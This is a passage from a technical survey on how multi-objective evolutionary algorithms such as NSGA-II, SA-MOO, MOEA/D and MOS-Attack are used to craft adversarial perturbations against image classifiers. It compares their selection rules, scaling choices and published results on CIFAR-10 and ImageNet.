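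The next population fills up front by front. If the first front had three members, all three would survive and the second front would supply the fourth. Here it has six members for four places, so NSGA-II ranks them by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a candidate. Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, write out the calculation. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front, takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the range of the whole front. It then adds up the results. The neighbours of C are B and G, so its distance is

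(0.60 − 0.25) / 0.90 + (60 − 10) / 400 = 0.39 + 0.125 ≈ 0.51

The candidates at the two ends, A and E, get an infinite distance and always come first. NSGA-II therefore keeps A, E, G and B, and discards C and F.

C, which changes 40 pixels, was the smallest working attack in the pool. The smallest working attack that survives this generation changes 60, while the untouched image and a harmless perturbation also survive. Zheng and colleagues describe a refinement that removes one candidate at a time and recalculates the distances after each removal. Here it would still remove C, but only after removing F and raising B's distance to 0.82.

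NSGA-II chooses parents by binary tournament. It draws two survivors at random and takes the one from the better front or, if they share a front, the one with the larger crowding distance. All four survivors are in the first front, so if the draw is A against G, the untouched image beats a working attack. Crossover and mutation then produce four new candidates, which take four queries to evaluate, and the cycle repeats.

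Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on nine mathematical problems with two objectives, allowing 25,000 evaluations per run. Compared with two other algorithms, NSGA-II spread its solutions best on all nine problems and came closest to the true front on seven. They could measure the distance to the true front because it is known for these problems. For an attack on a neural network it is unknown, so researchers have to compare the fronts that different algorithms find.

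### What NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA change

NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA keep non-dominated sorting but replace the crowding distance. *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Deb and Jain, 2014) introduced NSGA-III for problems with four or more objectives. NSGA-III spreads reference points evenly over the space of objective values and favours candidates close to the direction of each point. The user has to supply these points, whereas the crowding distance needs no settings.

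There is a mathematical reason for such a change. Zheng and colleagues report an earlier proof that NSGA-II needs exponential time on a very simple benchmark with three objectives, if its population is proportional in size to the front. NSGA-III needs only polynomial time. The difficulty arises because NSGA-II's crowding distance treats each objective separately. With two objectives, a candidate's neighbours on one are also its neighbours on the other, but with three this no longer holds. Suppose a candidate has the values (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), and its neighbours on the first objective are (0.49, 0.90, 0.10) and (0.51, 0.10, 0.90). They differ from it by only 0.01 on that objective but by 0.40 on each of the others. If the same happens on all three objectives, the candidate looks crowded although nothing is near it, and NSGA-II may discard it. This problem can affect Suzuki and colleagues'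 formulation for rotated images, which has three objectives, but not attacks with two.

AGE-MOEA adapts to the shape of the front. Panichella (2019), in *An Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm based on Non-Euclidean Geometry for Many-objective Optimization*, introduced it because a fixed measure of distance works well on some shapes and badly on others. The algorithm scales the objectives to run from 0 to 1, takes the candidate C closest to the middle of the first front, and estimates a curvature p from its M objective values:

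p = log M / (log M − log(C₁ + … + C_M))

With two objectives, a middle candidate at (0.5, 0.5) gives p = 1, a straight front. A candidate at (0.3, 0.3) gives p of about 0.58, a convex front, and one at (0.7, 0.7) gives p of about 1.94, a concave front. AGE-MOEA then measures distances with the norm for that p and scores each candidate by how close it is to the ideal point and how far it is from its nearest neighbour.

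The estimate of p is accurate only if a candidate lies near the true middle of the front. Panichella (2022), in *An Improved Pareto Front Modeling Algorithm for Large-scale Many-Objective Optimization*, gives the example of a quarter circle, where p should be 2 but a candidate somewhat off the middle gives 1.63. The successor, AGE-MOEA-II, solves for p iteratively and gets within 0.0001 of the right value in four steps. However, an attack front can have both a concave and a convex part, which happens if the confidence stays high at first, then drops and levels off. A better estimate does not solve this problem, because no single p describes both parts.

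Bartlett and colleagues used all three algorithms for attacks, and plain NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels.

### Why harmless candidates fill the population

All three algorithms first sort candidates by Pareto dominance, without checking whether they fool the model. A candidate that changes fewer pixels than every other is non-dominated whatever the model outputs. The sorting therefore gives a small change that fails to fool the model the same rank as a larger one that succeeds, and the spacing rule then keeps places for both in the population.

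In the smooth two-label model described earlier, for example, the label flips at size 3. If the front runs from size 0 to size 6 and the crowding distance spaces the candidates evenly, the failures cover half the range of sizes and half the range of confidences, so half of the population does not fool the model. These candidates also become parents, and many of their offspring will use up queries without fooling the model either.

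The harmless candidates are not always wasted, since they can be useful starting points, as in Liu and colleagues' text attack.

The problem is also less serious when a candidate is not a single altered input. *OASIS* (2026) uses NSGA-II to choose chains of text attacks, which run in sequence on the same text. Its objectives are the share of 100 development texts that a chain turns into adversarial examples and the amount of change it makes. A chain that succeeds on 40% of the texts with light edits is a reasonable alternative to one that succeeds on 70% with heavy edits. After the search, a separate ranking method picks one compromise from the front, and the attacker reuses that chain on other datasets and models.

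### Changing what counts as better

An attacker who wants only working examples can build that wish into the comparison. Deb and colleagues did this for constraints in general in the paper that introduced NSGA-II. Under their constrained domination:

- a candidate that meets the constraints beats one that breaks them;
- of two candidates that break them, the one with the smaller total violation wins;
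- ordinary dominance decides between two candidates that meet them.

No step compares a violation with an objective value, so the attacker does not have to choose a penalty weight.

If the constraint is a confidence below 0.4, C, E, G and H meet it and take all four places. C, E and G form the first front and H the second, so the population still contains different compromises. The harmless candidates follow in the order B, D, F, A, ranked by how far their confidence exceeds 0.4.

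Deb and Jain mention a milder option called cone-domination, which lets a large gain on one objective outweigh a small loss on the other. One way to do this is to replace the two objectives with mixtures, such as

confidence + 0.0005 × pixels and pixels + 50 × confidence

and apply ordinary dominance to these. B scores 0.605 and 40 while the untouched image scores 0.95 and 47.5, so B now dominates it. At these rates, ten extra pixels are acceptable if they lower the confidence by at least 0.2.

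| Rule | Survivors | Working attacks among them | Smallest working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dominance | A, B, E, G | 2 | 60 pixels |
| Cone-domination | B, C, E, G | 3 | 40 pixels |
| Constrained domination | C, E, G, H | 4 | 40 pixels |

Cone-domination keeps B, the harmless candidate that comes closest to working, and drops the two that barely affect the model. Its drawback, shared with weighted sums, is that the attacker has to choose exchange rates before seeing the front.

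### SA-MOO step by step

SA-MOO, the sparse attack by Williams and Li, goes further than either rule. It uses the encoding described earlier, with a fixed number of pixel positions (24 for CIFAR-10, 150 for ImageNet) and a change of −1, 0 or 1 for each colour channel. The population has only two members, and each generation has four steps:

1. **Crossover.** For each of the two candidates, the algorithm finds the pixels that only the other one lists. It removes up to 10% of the candidate's own pixels at random and copies the same number from the other, together with their colour changes.
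2. **Mutation.** It replaces 20% of the pixels in a targeted attack, or 40% in an untargeted one, with new ones drawn at random, as at the start of the search.
3. **Evaluation.** It submits the two new images to the model, which takes two queries.
4. **Selection.** It ranks the two parents and two offspring and keeps the best two.

A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about 500 generations. The list always has the same length, so a candidate changes fewer pixels only if more of its entries have 0 in all three channels. A new pixel has a 2.7% chance of this. A random starting candidate for CIFAR-10 changes 23.4 of its 24 pixels on average, and only selection can reduce this number substantially.

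For selection, Williams and Li keep the term "domination" but redefine it. One candidate dominates another in any of three cases:

- it fools the model and the other does not;
- both fool the model and it has the smaller l2 norm;
- neither fools the model and it has the lower loss.

This puts all candidates in a single order. Give each one the score

‖δ‖₂ if it fools the model, and 100 + loss if it does not

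On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 24 three-channel pixels has an l2 norm of at most √72, about 8.5. The loss of a failed attempt is never negative. Every success therefore scores below 9 and every failure at least 100, and the candidate with the lower score always dominates. Unless candidates tie, each front has one member, so non-dominated sorting is the same as sorting by score.

SA-MOO is therefore a lexicographic method that ranks success above perturbation size. If two candidates both fail, the one with the lower loss wins, even if it changes all 24 pixels and the other changes only 12. Once both fool the model, the search ignores the loss and prefers the smaller perturbation. This rule leaves one best candidate and a runner-up, so it does not preserve the "set of trade-off alternatives" that Williams and Li say their method searches for.

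In the example with eight candidates, with size measured in pixels, SA-MOO's rule gives the order C, G, H, E, B, D, F, A. Its four survivors are the same as under constrained domination. With only three places, constrained domination would keep C, E and G, since C and G dominate H, while SA-MOO would keep C, G and H, because E changes 400 pixels. E leaves a confidence of only 0.05 and might survive image compression, but that does not improve its rank under SA-MOO's rule.

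SA-MOO's selection rule closely resembles one that Deb and colleagues used for single-objective problems before extending their approach to several objectives. In their rule, a candidate that meets the constraints beats one that does not. If both candidates meet them, the one with the better objective value wins, and if neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins. These are SA-MOO's rules if the objective is the l2 norm and the constraint is misclassification. The match is close in an untargeted attack, because the margin loss measures how far the model is from changing its answer.

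In a targeted attack, SA-MOO ranks failed attempts by cross-entropy, which can order them differently than a margin would. Suppose one attempt leaves "frog" at 0.60 and the target "dog" at 0.30, while another leaves "frog" at 0.30 and "dog" at 0.28. Cross-entropy ranks the first attempt higher because it gives "dog" a higher probability. A margin would rank the second higher because "dog" trails "frog" by only 0.02.

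### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Williams and Li attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per model. On CIFAR-10 they used two classifiers trained on adversarial examples and a conventional one. Each attack had a budget of 1,000 queries, and targeted attacks aimed at five different labels per image. On ImageNet they ran only untargeted attacks, with 5,000 queries each. Every run used its whole budget, so the search could keep shrinking a perturbation after the first success.

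Williams and Li compared SA-MOO with two black-box alternatives: the same algorithm with ordinary dominance, and an adapted version of *Sparse-RS*, a random search by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020). The original Sparse-RS keeps a single candidate, swaps some of its pixels at random, fewer as the search proceeds, and accepts the result only if the loss falls. It always changes the full number of pixels it is allowed and stops at the first success. In their adaptation, they allowed a pixel's change to be zero and replaced the test on the loss with their own dominance rule.

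The table gives the success rate on CIFAR-10, followed by the average number of changed pixels.

| Model and attack | SA-MOO | Ordinary dominance | Adapted Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained 1, targeted | 44.2%, 18.4 | 8.6%, 23.5 | 44.2%, 21.2 |
| Adversarially trained 1, untargeted | 84.4%, 15.0 | 82.5%, 19.6 | 83.5%, 21.1 |
| Adversarially trained 2, targeted | 39.1%, 18.8 | 8.8%, 23.3 | 39.1%, 21.0 |
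| Adversarially trained 2, untargeted | 76.9%, 15.3 | 74.0%, 19.6 | 76.1%, 20.9 |
| Conventional, targeted | 86.5%, 19.0 | 9.0%, 19.4 | 84.4%, 21.9 |
| Conventional, untargeted | 91.5%, 18.9 | 87.3%, 20.2 | 90.1%, 20.3 |

The captions of Williams and Li's two CIFAR-10 tables appear to swap their panels. According to their text, ordinary dominance did badly in the targeted attacks, which fits the rates above.

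Ordinary dominance lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points in untargeted attacks but by 30 points or more in targeted ones, probably because untargeted attacks with this many pixels are easy. Croce and colleagues needed a median of only 25 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier with 150 pixels, so an untargeted search can waste much of its budget and still succeed. A targeted attack needs a long series of improvements to reach the chosen label, and a harmless candidate that holds one of only two places can block many of them.

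The size of the drop is still weak evidence about NSGA-II itself, because Williams and Li describe selection by rank alone, without a crowding distance. In NSGA-II, the candidate with the lowest loss sits at one end of the first front, so it gets an infinite crowding distance and survives. Selection by rank alone does not protect that candidate when more than two candidates share the first front.

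The targeted success rates under ordinary dominance are also strangely similar across the three models, ranging only from 8.6% to 9.0%, while SA-MOO's range from 39.1% to 86.5%. A search that was merely less efficient should have done better on the weaker model. This suggests that the search stalled early and succeeded only in the easiest cases. NSGA-II with a normal population size might do much better, but Williams and Li did not test it.

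On ImageNet all three methods came close to the ceiling, with one exception:

| Model, untargeted | SA-MOO | Ordinary dominance | Adapted Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained 1 | 99.2%, 134.0 | 99.1%, 135.7 | 97.2%, 146.7 |
| Adversarially trained 2 | 99.2%, 133.8 | 99.1%, 135.5 | 97.6%, 142.3 |
| MobileNet | 98.2%, 113.4 | 98.2%, 133.9 | 97.7%, 135.1 |
| ResNet50 | 97.6%, 130.6 | 86.3%, 133.8 | 96.9%, 134.4 |

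Part of the apparent saving in pixels comes from the random start, which lists 150 pixels but leaves about four of them unchanged, for an average of 146 changed. On the adversarially trained models, SA-MOO removed only about 12 more pixels in 5,000 queries, and adapted Sparse-RS removed almost none on the first of these models.

Williams and Li also report lower l2 norms for SA-MOO, such as 11.9 against 14.4 for adapted Sparse-RS in the targeted attack on the first CIFAR-10 model. These values may be squared lengths, since the Euclidean length of a 24-pixel change cannot exceed about 8.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The comparison still holds if both values use the same formula.

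They also tested a defence called RND, which adds random noise to each query so that small differences in the model's output become unreliable. On the conventional CIFAR-10 classifier, RND lowered SA-MOO's success rate from 91.5% to 85.4% in untargeted attacks and from 86.5% to 83.3% in targeted ones. Adapted Sparse-RS's success rate fell by a similar amount in untargeted attacks and by less in targeted ones.

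SA-MOO also beat three white-box attacks, which is consistent with Croce and colleagues' earlier finding that random search can outdo gradient methods when only a few pixels may change. With a limit of 50 pixels, one ImageNet classifier misclassified 98.2% of the images under the original Sparse-RS, against 87.0% under the best white-box attack. Croce and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete choice of pixels, which gradient methods handle poorly. GreedyFool, one of the white-box attacks that Williams and Li compared with SA-MOO, changed about 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and still succeeded in only 2.4% of the targeted attacks on the first model. It was hardly a sparse attack in that test, so its result is a poor benchmark.

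### How much of SA-MOO is evolutionary

Williams and Li ran SA-MOO with and without crossover on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The success rates were identical in all four comparisons, and the average number of changed pixels differed by at most 0.02. They kept crossover in the algorithm, but explain that two candidates offer little variation and soon become alike, after which the search relies on mutation alone.

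Mutation, whose operator comes from Sparse-RS, matters much more. Williams and Li tried 25 combinations of crossover and mutation rates on 100 images, first with a fixed mutation rate and then with the shrinking schedule of Croce and colleagues. Success rates varied by roughly 25 percentage points with the fixed rate but only about five with the shrinking one.

Without crossover or a front, SA-MOO is a local search that mutates two candidates and keeps the best two of the resulting four. Adapted Sparse-RS does the same with one candidate. As expected of such similar procedures, their success rates on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models differ by at most one percentage point. SA-MOO's remaining advantage on CIFAR-10 is that it changes 1 to 6 fewer pixels.

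The second candidate may account for this, since it gives the search a fallback, but tuning is an equally good explanation. Williams and Li chose SA-MOO's rates after testing on one of the models in the comparison, but kept the adapted Sparse-RS at settings that Croce and colleagues had chosen for a different goal, finding any working attack quickly. Running SA-MOO with one, two and twenty candidates under the same mutation schedule would separate the two effects.

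The evidence is strongest for the new rule. It made targeted attacks work in SA-MOO, and it worked about as well in a random search without a population. An attacker who wants one successful adversarial example with a small perturbation can therefore use the rule without an MOEA, but a tester who wants several successful examples with different trade-offs needs a rule that keeps a Pareto front, such as constrained domination.

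Sparse-RS was the only black-box baseline in these tests. It was a reasonable choice, and *Sparse-PGD* (2024) still uses it as the black-box part of a standard robustness test for sparse attacks. However, researchers have since developed other kinds of search. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists methods that rearrange a few existing pixels, choose replacement pixels by Bayesian search, or use reinforcement learning to learn where to attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first, then queries the target one pixel at a time, and achieves state-of-the-art success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

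## Selection by decomposition: MOEA/D

NSGA-II ranks the candidates in a population against each other. MOEA/D (Zhang and Li, 2007) instead splits the multi-objective problem into many single-objective subproblems and keeps the best solution found so far for each one. Each subproblem weights the objectives differently, so solving them all should produce solutions along the whole front without a crowding distance.

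### The Tchebycheff function

Each subproblem needs a scalarisation, a formula that turns the objectives into one number. A weighted sum would do, but it cannot reach solutions in a concave part of the front. MOEA/D therefore often uses the Tchebycheff function, which for two objectives is

g(x) = max( w₁ · |f₁(x) − z₁|, w₂ · |f₂(x) − z₂| )

The weights w₁ and w₂ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The reference point z consists of the lowest possible value of each objective. These values are usually unknown, so the algorithm uses the lowest ones it has found so far. The value of g is the larger of the two objectives' weighted distances from z, and a lower g is better.

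The earlier concave front had three perturbations, and no weighted sum could select V, the smaller of the two working attacks. Here the reference point is (0.02, 0), and dividing the number of changed pixels by 80 puts it on a scale similar to that of the confidence.

| Weight on confidence | U (0.95, 0 pixels) | V (0.45, 60 pixels) | W (0.02, 80 pixels) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.279 | 0.525 | 0.700 | U |
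| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.375 | 0.500 | V |
| 0.8 | 0.744 | 0.344 | 0.200 | W |

V has the lowest score for every weight between about 0.45 and 0.70. Zhang and Li note that each Pareto-optimal solution minimises the Tchebycheff function under some set of weights.

The function's drawback is that it ignores the smaller term. At a weight of 0.8, V's score comes entirely from its confidence. A perturbation with a confidence of 0.449 and 90 changed pixels would score 0.343 and replace V, although it changes 30 more pixels to lower the confidence by only 0.001. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, 2024) describes the related problem of ties. At the same weight, a perturbation with V's confidence and 75 changed pixels gets the same score as V, although V dominates it. Adding a small multiple of the summed terms to the score breaks such ties, but Li knows of no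 rule for choosing the multiple.

Zhang and Li also tested a third scalarisation, penalty-based boundary intersection. It draws a line from the reference point in a direction set by the weights, and minimises a solution's distance along the line plus a penalty for its distance from the line. On two test problems with three objectives, this spread the solutions much more evenly than the Tchebycheff function did. The user has to choose the size of the penalty.

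### MOEA/D step by step

With two objectives and 100 subproblems, the weights are (0, 1), (1/99, 98/99) and so on up to (1, 0). Before the search, the algorithm finds the T closest weight vectors for each subproblem, including its own. These form its neighbourhood. It then creates one starting solution per subproblem and sets the reference point. In each generation, it works through the subproblems in turn:

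1. **Mating.** It picks two solutions at random from the neighbourhood and combines them into a new candidate by crossover and mutation.
2. **Evaluation.** It calculates the candidate's objectives, which in an attack takes a query. If the candidate has the lowest value yet on some objective, the reference point moves to that value.
3. **Replacement.** It compares the candidate with the current solution of every neighbour, each time using that neighbour's weights, and replaces the solution if the candidate scores at least as well.

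The algorithm can also keep an archive of all non-dominated solutions it has found.

Neighbours share solutions because similar weights should have similar best solutions. In an attack, a perturbation that suits the weights (0.50, 0.50) is probably a good start for (0.51, 0.49). If the neighbourhood size T is very small, parents are nearly identical and the search explores little. If T is very large, parents may come from subproblems with quite different solutions. On one of Zhang and Li's test problems, any T from 10 to 50 worked well.

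Zhang and Li compared MOEA/D with NSGA-II on seven mathematical test problems, with T = 20 and 250 generations. The two algorithms found solutions of about the same quality with two objectives, but MOEA/D found better ones with three. MOEA/D also took about half the computing time with two objectives, but this matters little in an attack because most of the time goes into running the model. More relevant to attackers, in a single run with a population of 20, MOEA/D found 20 evenly spread Pareto-optimal solutions, while NSGA-II did not reach the front in the same number of generations.

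In the original replacement step, one good candidate can replace every solution in a neighbourhood, leaving up to T copies of itself. Li calls this strategy greedy and harmful to diversity. *Multiobjective optimization problems with complicated Pareto sets, MOEA/D and NSGA-II* (2009) introduced a version that creates candidates by differential evolution and adds two safeguards. With probability δ, the algorithm restricts mating and replacement to the neighbourhood; otherwise, it uses the whole population. Each candidate may also replace at most n_r solutions.

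### The version that Suzuki and colleagues used

Suzuki and colleagues used MOEA/D with the Tchebycheff function, differential evolution and both safeguards in all four of their experiments. Each neighbourhood had 10 members, δ was 0.8 and n_r was 1. A new candidate therefore had an 80% chance of competing only within its neighbourhood and a 20% chance of competing anywhere in the population, and it could replace at most one solution. Working attacks always replaced failed ones, and the Tchebycheff score decided only between candidates that both met the constraints.

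Suzuki and colleagues add the unperturbed image to the first population as a candidate with all variables set to zero. This candidate does not always survive, because when the confidence has to stay below a threshold, it violates the constraint and is replaced by any working attack that competes with it.

Their algorithm updates only a fifth of the subproblems in each generation. It selects the best solution for each objective and fills the remaining places by tournament. Zhang, Liu and Li (2009) had proposed a strategy for dividing effort among subproblems in *The performance of a new version of MOEA/D*. With a population of 500, a fifth is 100 new candidates per generation, so 1,000 generations take about 100,000 queries, plus 500 for the first population. Updating every subproblem would have taken about 500,000.

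GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries per image on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 100,000 queries would be enough to attack about 124 images, although with only one adversarial example for each.

### Experiment 1: from a few strong changes to many weak ones

This experiment produced the attacks on the frog image described earlier. Its two objectives were the number of changed pixels and the total change. The target was a small convolutional network that Suzuki and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It classified the original image as a frog with 99.3% confidence. The search had 3,072 variables, one for each colour value.

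The final attacks altered between 15 and more than 400 pixels each, and Suzuki and colleagues show three of them. The network classified all three as "deer", with confidences of 50.3%, 45.9% and 41.8%. Two altered similar parts of the image, but the third had a different pattern, so the front was not simply one perturbation at different strengths.

The search did not start from purely random candidates. Suzuki and colleagues divided the first population into eight groups and gave each its own limits, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 255:

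| Group | Largest share changed | Largest change per value | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 100 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 35% | 50 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 33 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 65% | 25 | 16.3 |
| 7 | 80% | 20 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 95% | 16 | 15.2 |

The product is the largest average change over the whole image. It is similar for the last six groups, so each successive group spreads roughly the same total change over more of the image. Changes also had to be at least 150 in size in the first group and at least 100 in the second. The first population therefore already ranged from sparse, strong perturbations to dense, weak ones, the trade-off the search was meant to find.

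This makes it hard to tell how much of the final range MOEA/D found by itself. If the percentages refer to the 3,072 colour values, the first group changed at most 15 of them, which is also the lower end of the final range. A second run from an ordinary random start would have shown whether the algorithm can reach such sparse attacks without starting near them. At the upper end, the search clearly moved away from its starting point, since the last group was allowed to change almost the entire image.

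### Experiment 2: an attack that survives rotation

The second experiment used the same image and network but required the attack to work under rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. Its three objectives, described earlier, were the mean confidence in "frog" over the rotations, the standard deviation of that confidence and the size of the perturbation. Two constraints kept the confidence below 10% for the unrotated image and the mean below 50%. The population was again 500, but the search ran for 2,000 generations.

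Suzuki and colleagues picked one solution from the final front and reported its results at nine angles:

| Rotation | "Frog" before the attack | "Frog" after the attack | Top label after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 26.8% | 1.0% | Cat, 65.1% |
| −45° | 20.9% | 1.2% | Cat, 69.3% |
| −30° | 98.9% | 0.9% | Truck, 96.3% |
| −15° | 90.6% | 1.8% | Bird, 65.6% |
| 0° | 99.3% | 3.6% | Deer, 77.0% |
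| 15° | 99.5% | 5.9% | Truck, 44.0% |
| 30° | 94.6% | 2.7% | Truck, 64.5% |
| 45° | 77.0% | 1.1% | Cat, 60.6% |
| 60° | 70.5% | 3.2% | Cat, 47.6% |

The attack lowered the mean confidence in "frog" from 75% to 2.4%, and the highest confidence after the attack was 5.9%. It caused seven of the nine errors, because the network already mistook the clean image for a cat at −45° and −60°.

The wrong label changes with the angle, so this method would need a different objective to produce a robust targeted attack. Suzuki and colleagues also did not repeat the search without the standard deviation, so the experiment does not show whether including it made the attack more robust.

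Making the attack robust to rotation took many queries. The search created about 200,000 candidates, and if it tested each at the nine angles in the table, it made about 1.8 million queries for one image.

### Why the objectives need scaling

Unlike dominance, the Tchebycheff function compares the objectives with each other, so their units matter. In experiment 1, for example, changing 15 colour values by 150 each gives a count of 15 and a total change of 2,250. With equal weights, only the total change affects the score. Suzuki and colleagues' formula does not scale the objectives to correct this, which is another reason to suspect that the eight starting groups contributed much of the range.

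The problem is worse for an attack that minimises the margin and the number of changed pixels. With the version of the margin that runs from −1 to 1, the reference point is (−1, 0). On a 224 × 224 image, suppose perturbation P changes 100 pixels and flips the label, with a margin of −0.4, while perturbation Q changes 2 pixels and hardly affects the model, with a margin of 0.7. A subproblem with a weight of 0.95 on the margin and 0.05 on the pixel count should rank P above Q.

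With raw pixel counts it prefers Q:

- P scores max(0.95 × 0.6, 0.05 × 100) = 5
- Q scores max(0.95 × 1.7, 0.05 × 2) = 1.615

One remedy is to divide the count by 50,176, the number of pixels in the image. P then scores 0.57 and beats Q, but the count hardly affects the scores. At these weights, a perturbation with a margin of −0.4 scores 0.57 even if it changes every pixel. With equal weights, the count affects the score of a perturbation with this margin only when it exceeds about 30,000 pixels.

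Zhang and Li instead subtract the reference value from each objective and divide by the difference between that objective's largest value in the current population and the reference value. If the largest values are a margin of 1 and 400 changed pixels, P becomes (0.30, 0.25) and Q becomes (0.85, 0.005). The last column of the table shows for how many of 100 evenly spaced weight vectors Q scores better than P.

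| Scaling | P's score | Q's score | Weight vectors that prefer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixel count | 5.00 | 1.62 | 98 |
| Count divided by 50,176 | 0.57 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Both objectives scaled by the population | 0.29 | 0.81 | 23 |

Only the last method makes the weights reflect the intended trade-off between the two objectives. Zhang and Li multiplied one objective of a test problem by ten and found that this method spread the solutions much more evenly.

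The scaling depends on the population, however. If the search starts with random changes to nearly every pixel, the largest count is close to 50,176 and the scaling is almost the same as in the second row. Large perturbations then carry little penalty, so they may survive long and keep the scale wide. An attacker can avoid this by starting with sparse candidates or by setting the upper end of the scale to the largest acceptable number of pixels. Poor scaling may be one reason MOEA/D produced such large perturbations in Bartlett and colleagues' comparison.

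### Even weights and uneven fronts

Scaling corrects the range of a front but not its shape. Li explains that evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced solutions only if the front is flat (a straight line when there are two objectives). On a strongly curved front the solutions cluster, and on a front with gaps some weights yield no distinct solution. *Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes* (2017) notes that decomposition-based algorithms often do surprisingly well on the most widely used test problems. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Decompose*, attribute this dependence on front shape to reference points and subproblems that do not adapt to the front.

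Attack fronts are rarely straight, and the margin objective also creates a gap, since it jumps when the label flips. In the smooth two-label model from earlier, the margin drops from 0 to −0.5 at a perturbation size of 3. If sizes run up to 6 and both objectives are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the subproblems divide as follows:

| Weight on the margin | Best solution |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | A perturbation that does not fool the model |
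| 0.50 to 0.67 | The smallest working attack |
| Above 0.67 | A larger working attack |

Half of the subproblems search for perturbations that fail, just as half of NSGA-II's population did in the same model. But because no solution exists in the gap, about a sixth of the subproblems have the same optimum, the smallest working attack. This duplication is a flaw in a general-purpose optimiser, but it is useful here because most attackers want that solution.

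An attacker could go further and drop all subproblems with a weight below 0.50. Dominance-based selection offers no direct way to do this. But the threshold depends on the image and the target model. Li describes methods that adjust the weights during the search, for example by deleting weight vectors in crowded regions and adding them in sparse ones. Other methods fit a model to the solutions found so far and choose weights from the predicted front. Neither kind needs extra queries, but a method that only evens out the spread would also move subproblems away from the smallest working attack.

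With three objectives, as in the rotation experiment, how the weights enter the formula also matters. Suzuki and colleagues multiply each distance by its weight. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Scalarizing Functions in Decomposition-Based Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, divide instead, because this turns evenly spread weights into evenly spread solutions. With two objectives, dividing only reverses the order of the subproblems, but with three it moves the solutions. For example, multiplying by the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) aims at distances in the ratio 1 : 8 : 8, while dividing by them aims at 8 : 1 : 1.

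Jiang and colleagues also show that two solutions at the ends of a front can displace several in the middle. This happens when the middle solutions are still so far from the front that the end solutions score better even under balanced weights. In an attack, the untouched image and images close to it are at one end from the first generation, while most other candidates are still poor. Letting each candidate replace only one solution slows this displacement but does not rule it out.

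### MOS-Attack: decomposition with gradients

The Tchebycheff function does not require an evolutionary search. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applies a smoothed form of it in a white-box attack, where the attacker can calculate gradients. Its objectives are eight loss functions that measure the model's error in different ways, including the cross-entropy loss, the margin and four formulas that earlier researchers found by automated search. A fixed l-infinity limit controls the size of the perturbation, so size is not an objective.

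They saw three obstacles to using ordinary decomposition here. It needs many solutions to cover a front with eight objectives, good weights are hard to choose, and the maximum in the formula has kinks at which no gradient exists. MOS-Attack therefore replaces the separate subproblems with one problem for a small set of K perturbations:

1. For each loss, take the highest value that any perturbation in the set achieves.
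2. Take the lowest of these eight values.
3. Change all K perturbations together to raise it.

Each loss needs only one perturbation that does well on it, and different losses can have different perturbations. All weights are equal and the reference point is 0. Because the search maximises the losses, it moves away from this point instead of towards it.

Smooth approximations replace the highest and lowest values, so that gradients exist everywhere. If fᵢ(δₖ) is the value of loss i for perturbation k, the attack maximises

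g = −μ · log Σᵢ ( 1 / Σₖ exp(fᵢ(δₖ)/μ) )

where a smaller μ gives a closer approximation. For example, one perturbation might have losses of 5 and 1, and another 2 and 4. The best values are 5 for the first loss and 4 for the second, so the exact result is 4. With μ = 1, the smooth formula gives about 3.74. An existing gradient method, APGD, then improves the set over 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 17 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255 and 5,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255. The table gives success rates for three of the models. MOS-Attack used five perturbations, and the cross-entropy attack had five restarts.

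| Model | APGD, cross-entropy only | APGD, eight losses separately | MOS-Attack, eight losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, CIFAR-10 | 39.28% | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 45.95% | 48.04% | 48.14% |
| WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 59.12% | 61.26% | 61.14% |

Across all 17 models, MOS-Attack beat the cross-entropy attack by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Its advantage over running the eight losses separately is much less clear. It did better on ten models and worse on seven, never by more than 0.2 points, but it used five perturbations instead of eight, which saves some computation.

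Most of the gain seems to come from the choice of losses. On one of the largest CIFAR-10 models, MOS-Attack succeeded on 31.47% of the images with cross-entropy, the margin and a rescaled margin. With three of the losses from automated search, it succeeded on 33.60%, slightly more than with all eight. It combined the losses in the same way both times.

The losses also conflicted little, so decomposition had little to resolve. After filtering out redundant perturbations, Guo and colleagues found that 61.3% of the remaining adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet did well on all eight losses at once. A single perturbation per image was therefore nearly enough. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was at most 0.76 percentage points below that of the best of 40 separate attacks (eight losses with five restarts each).

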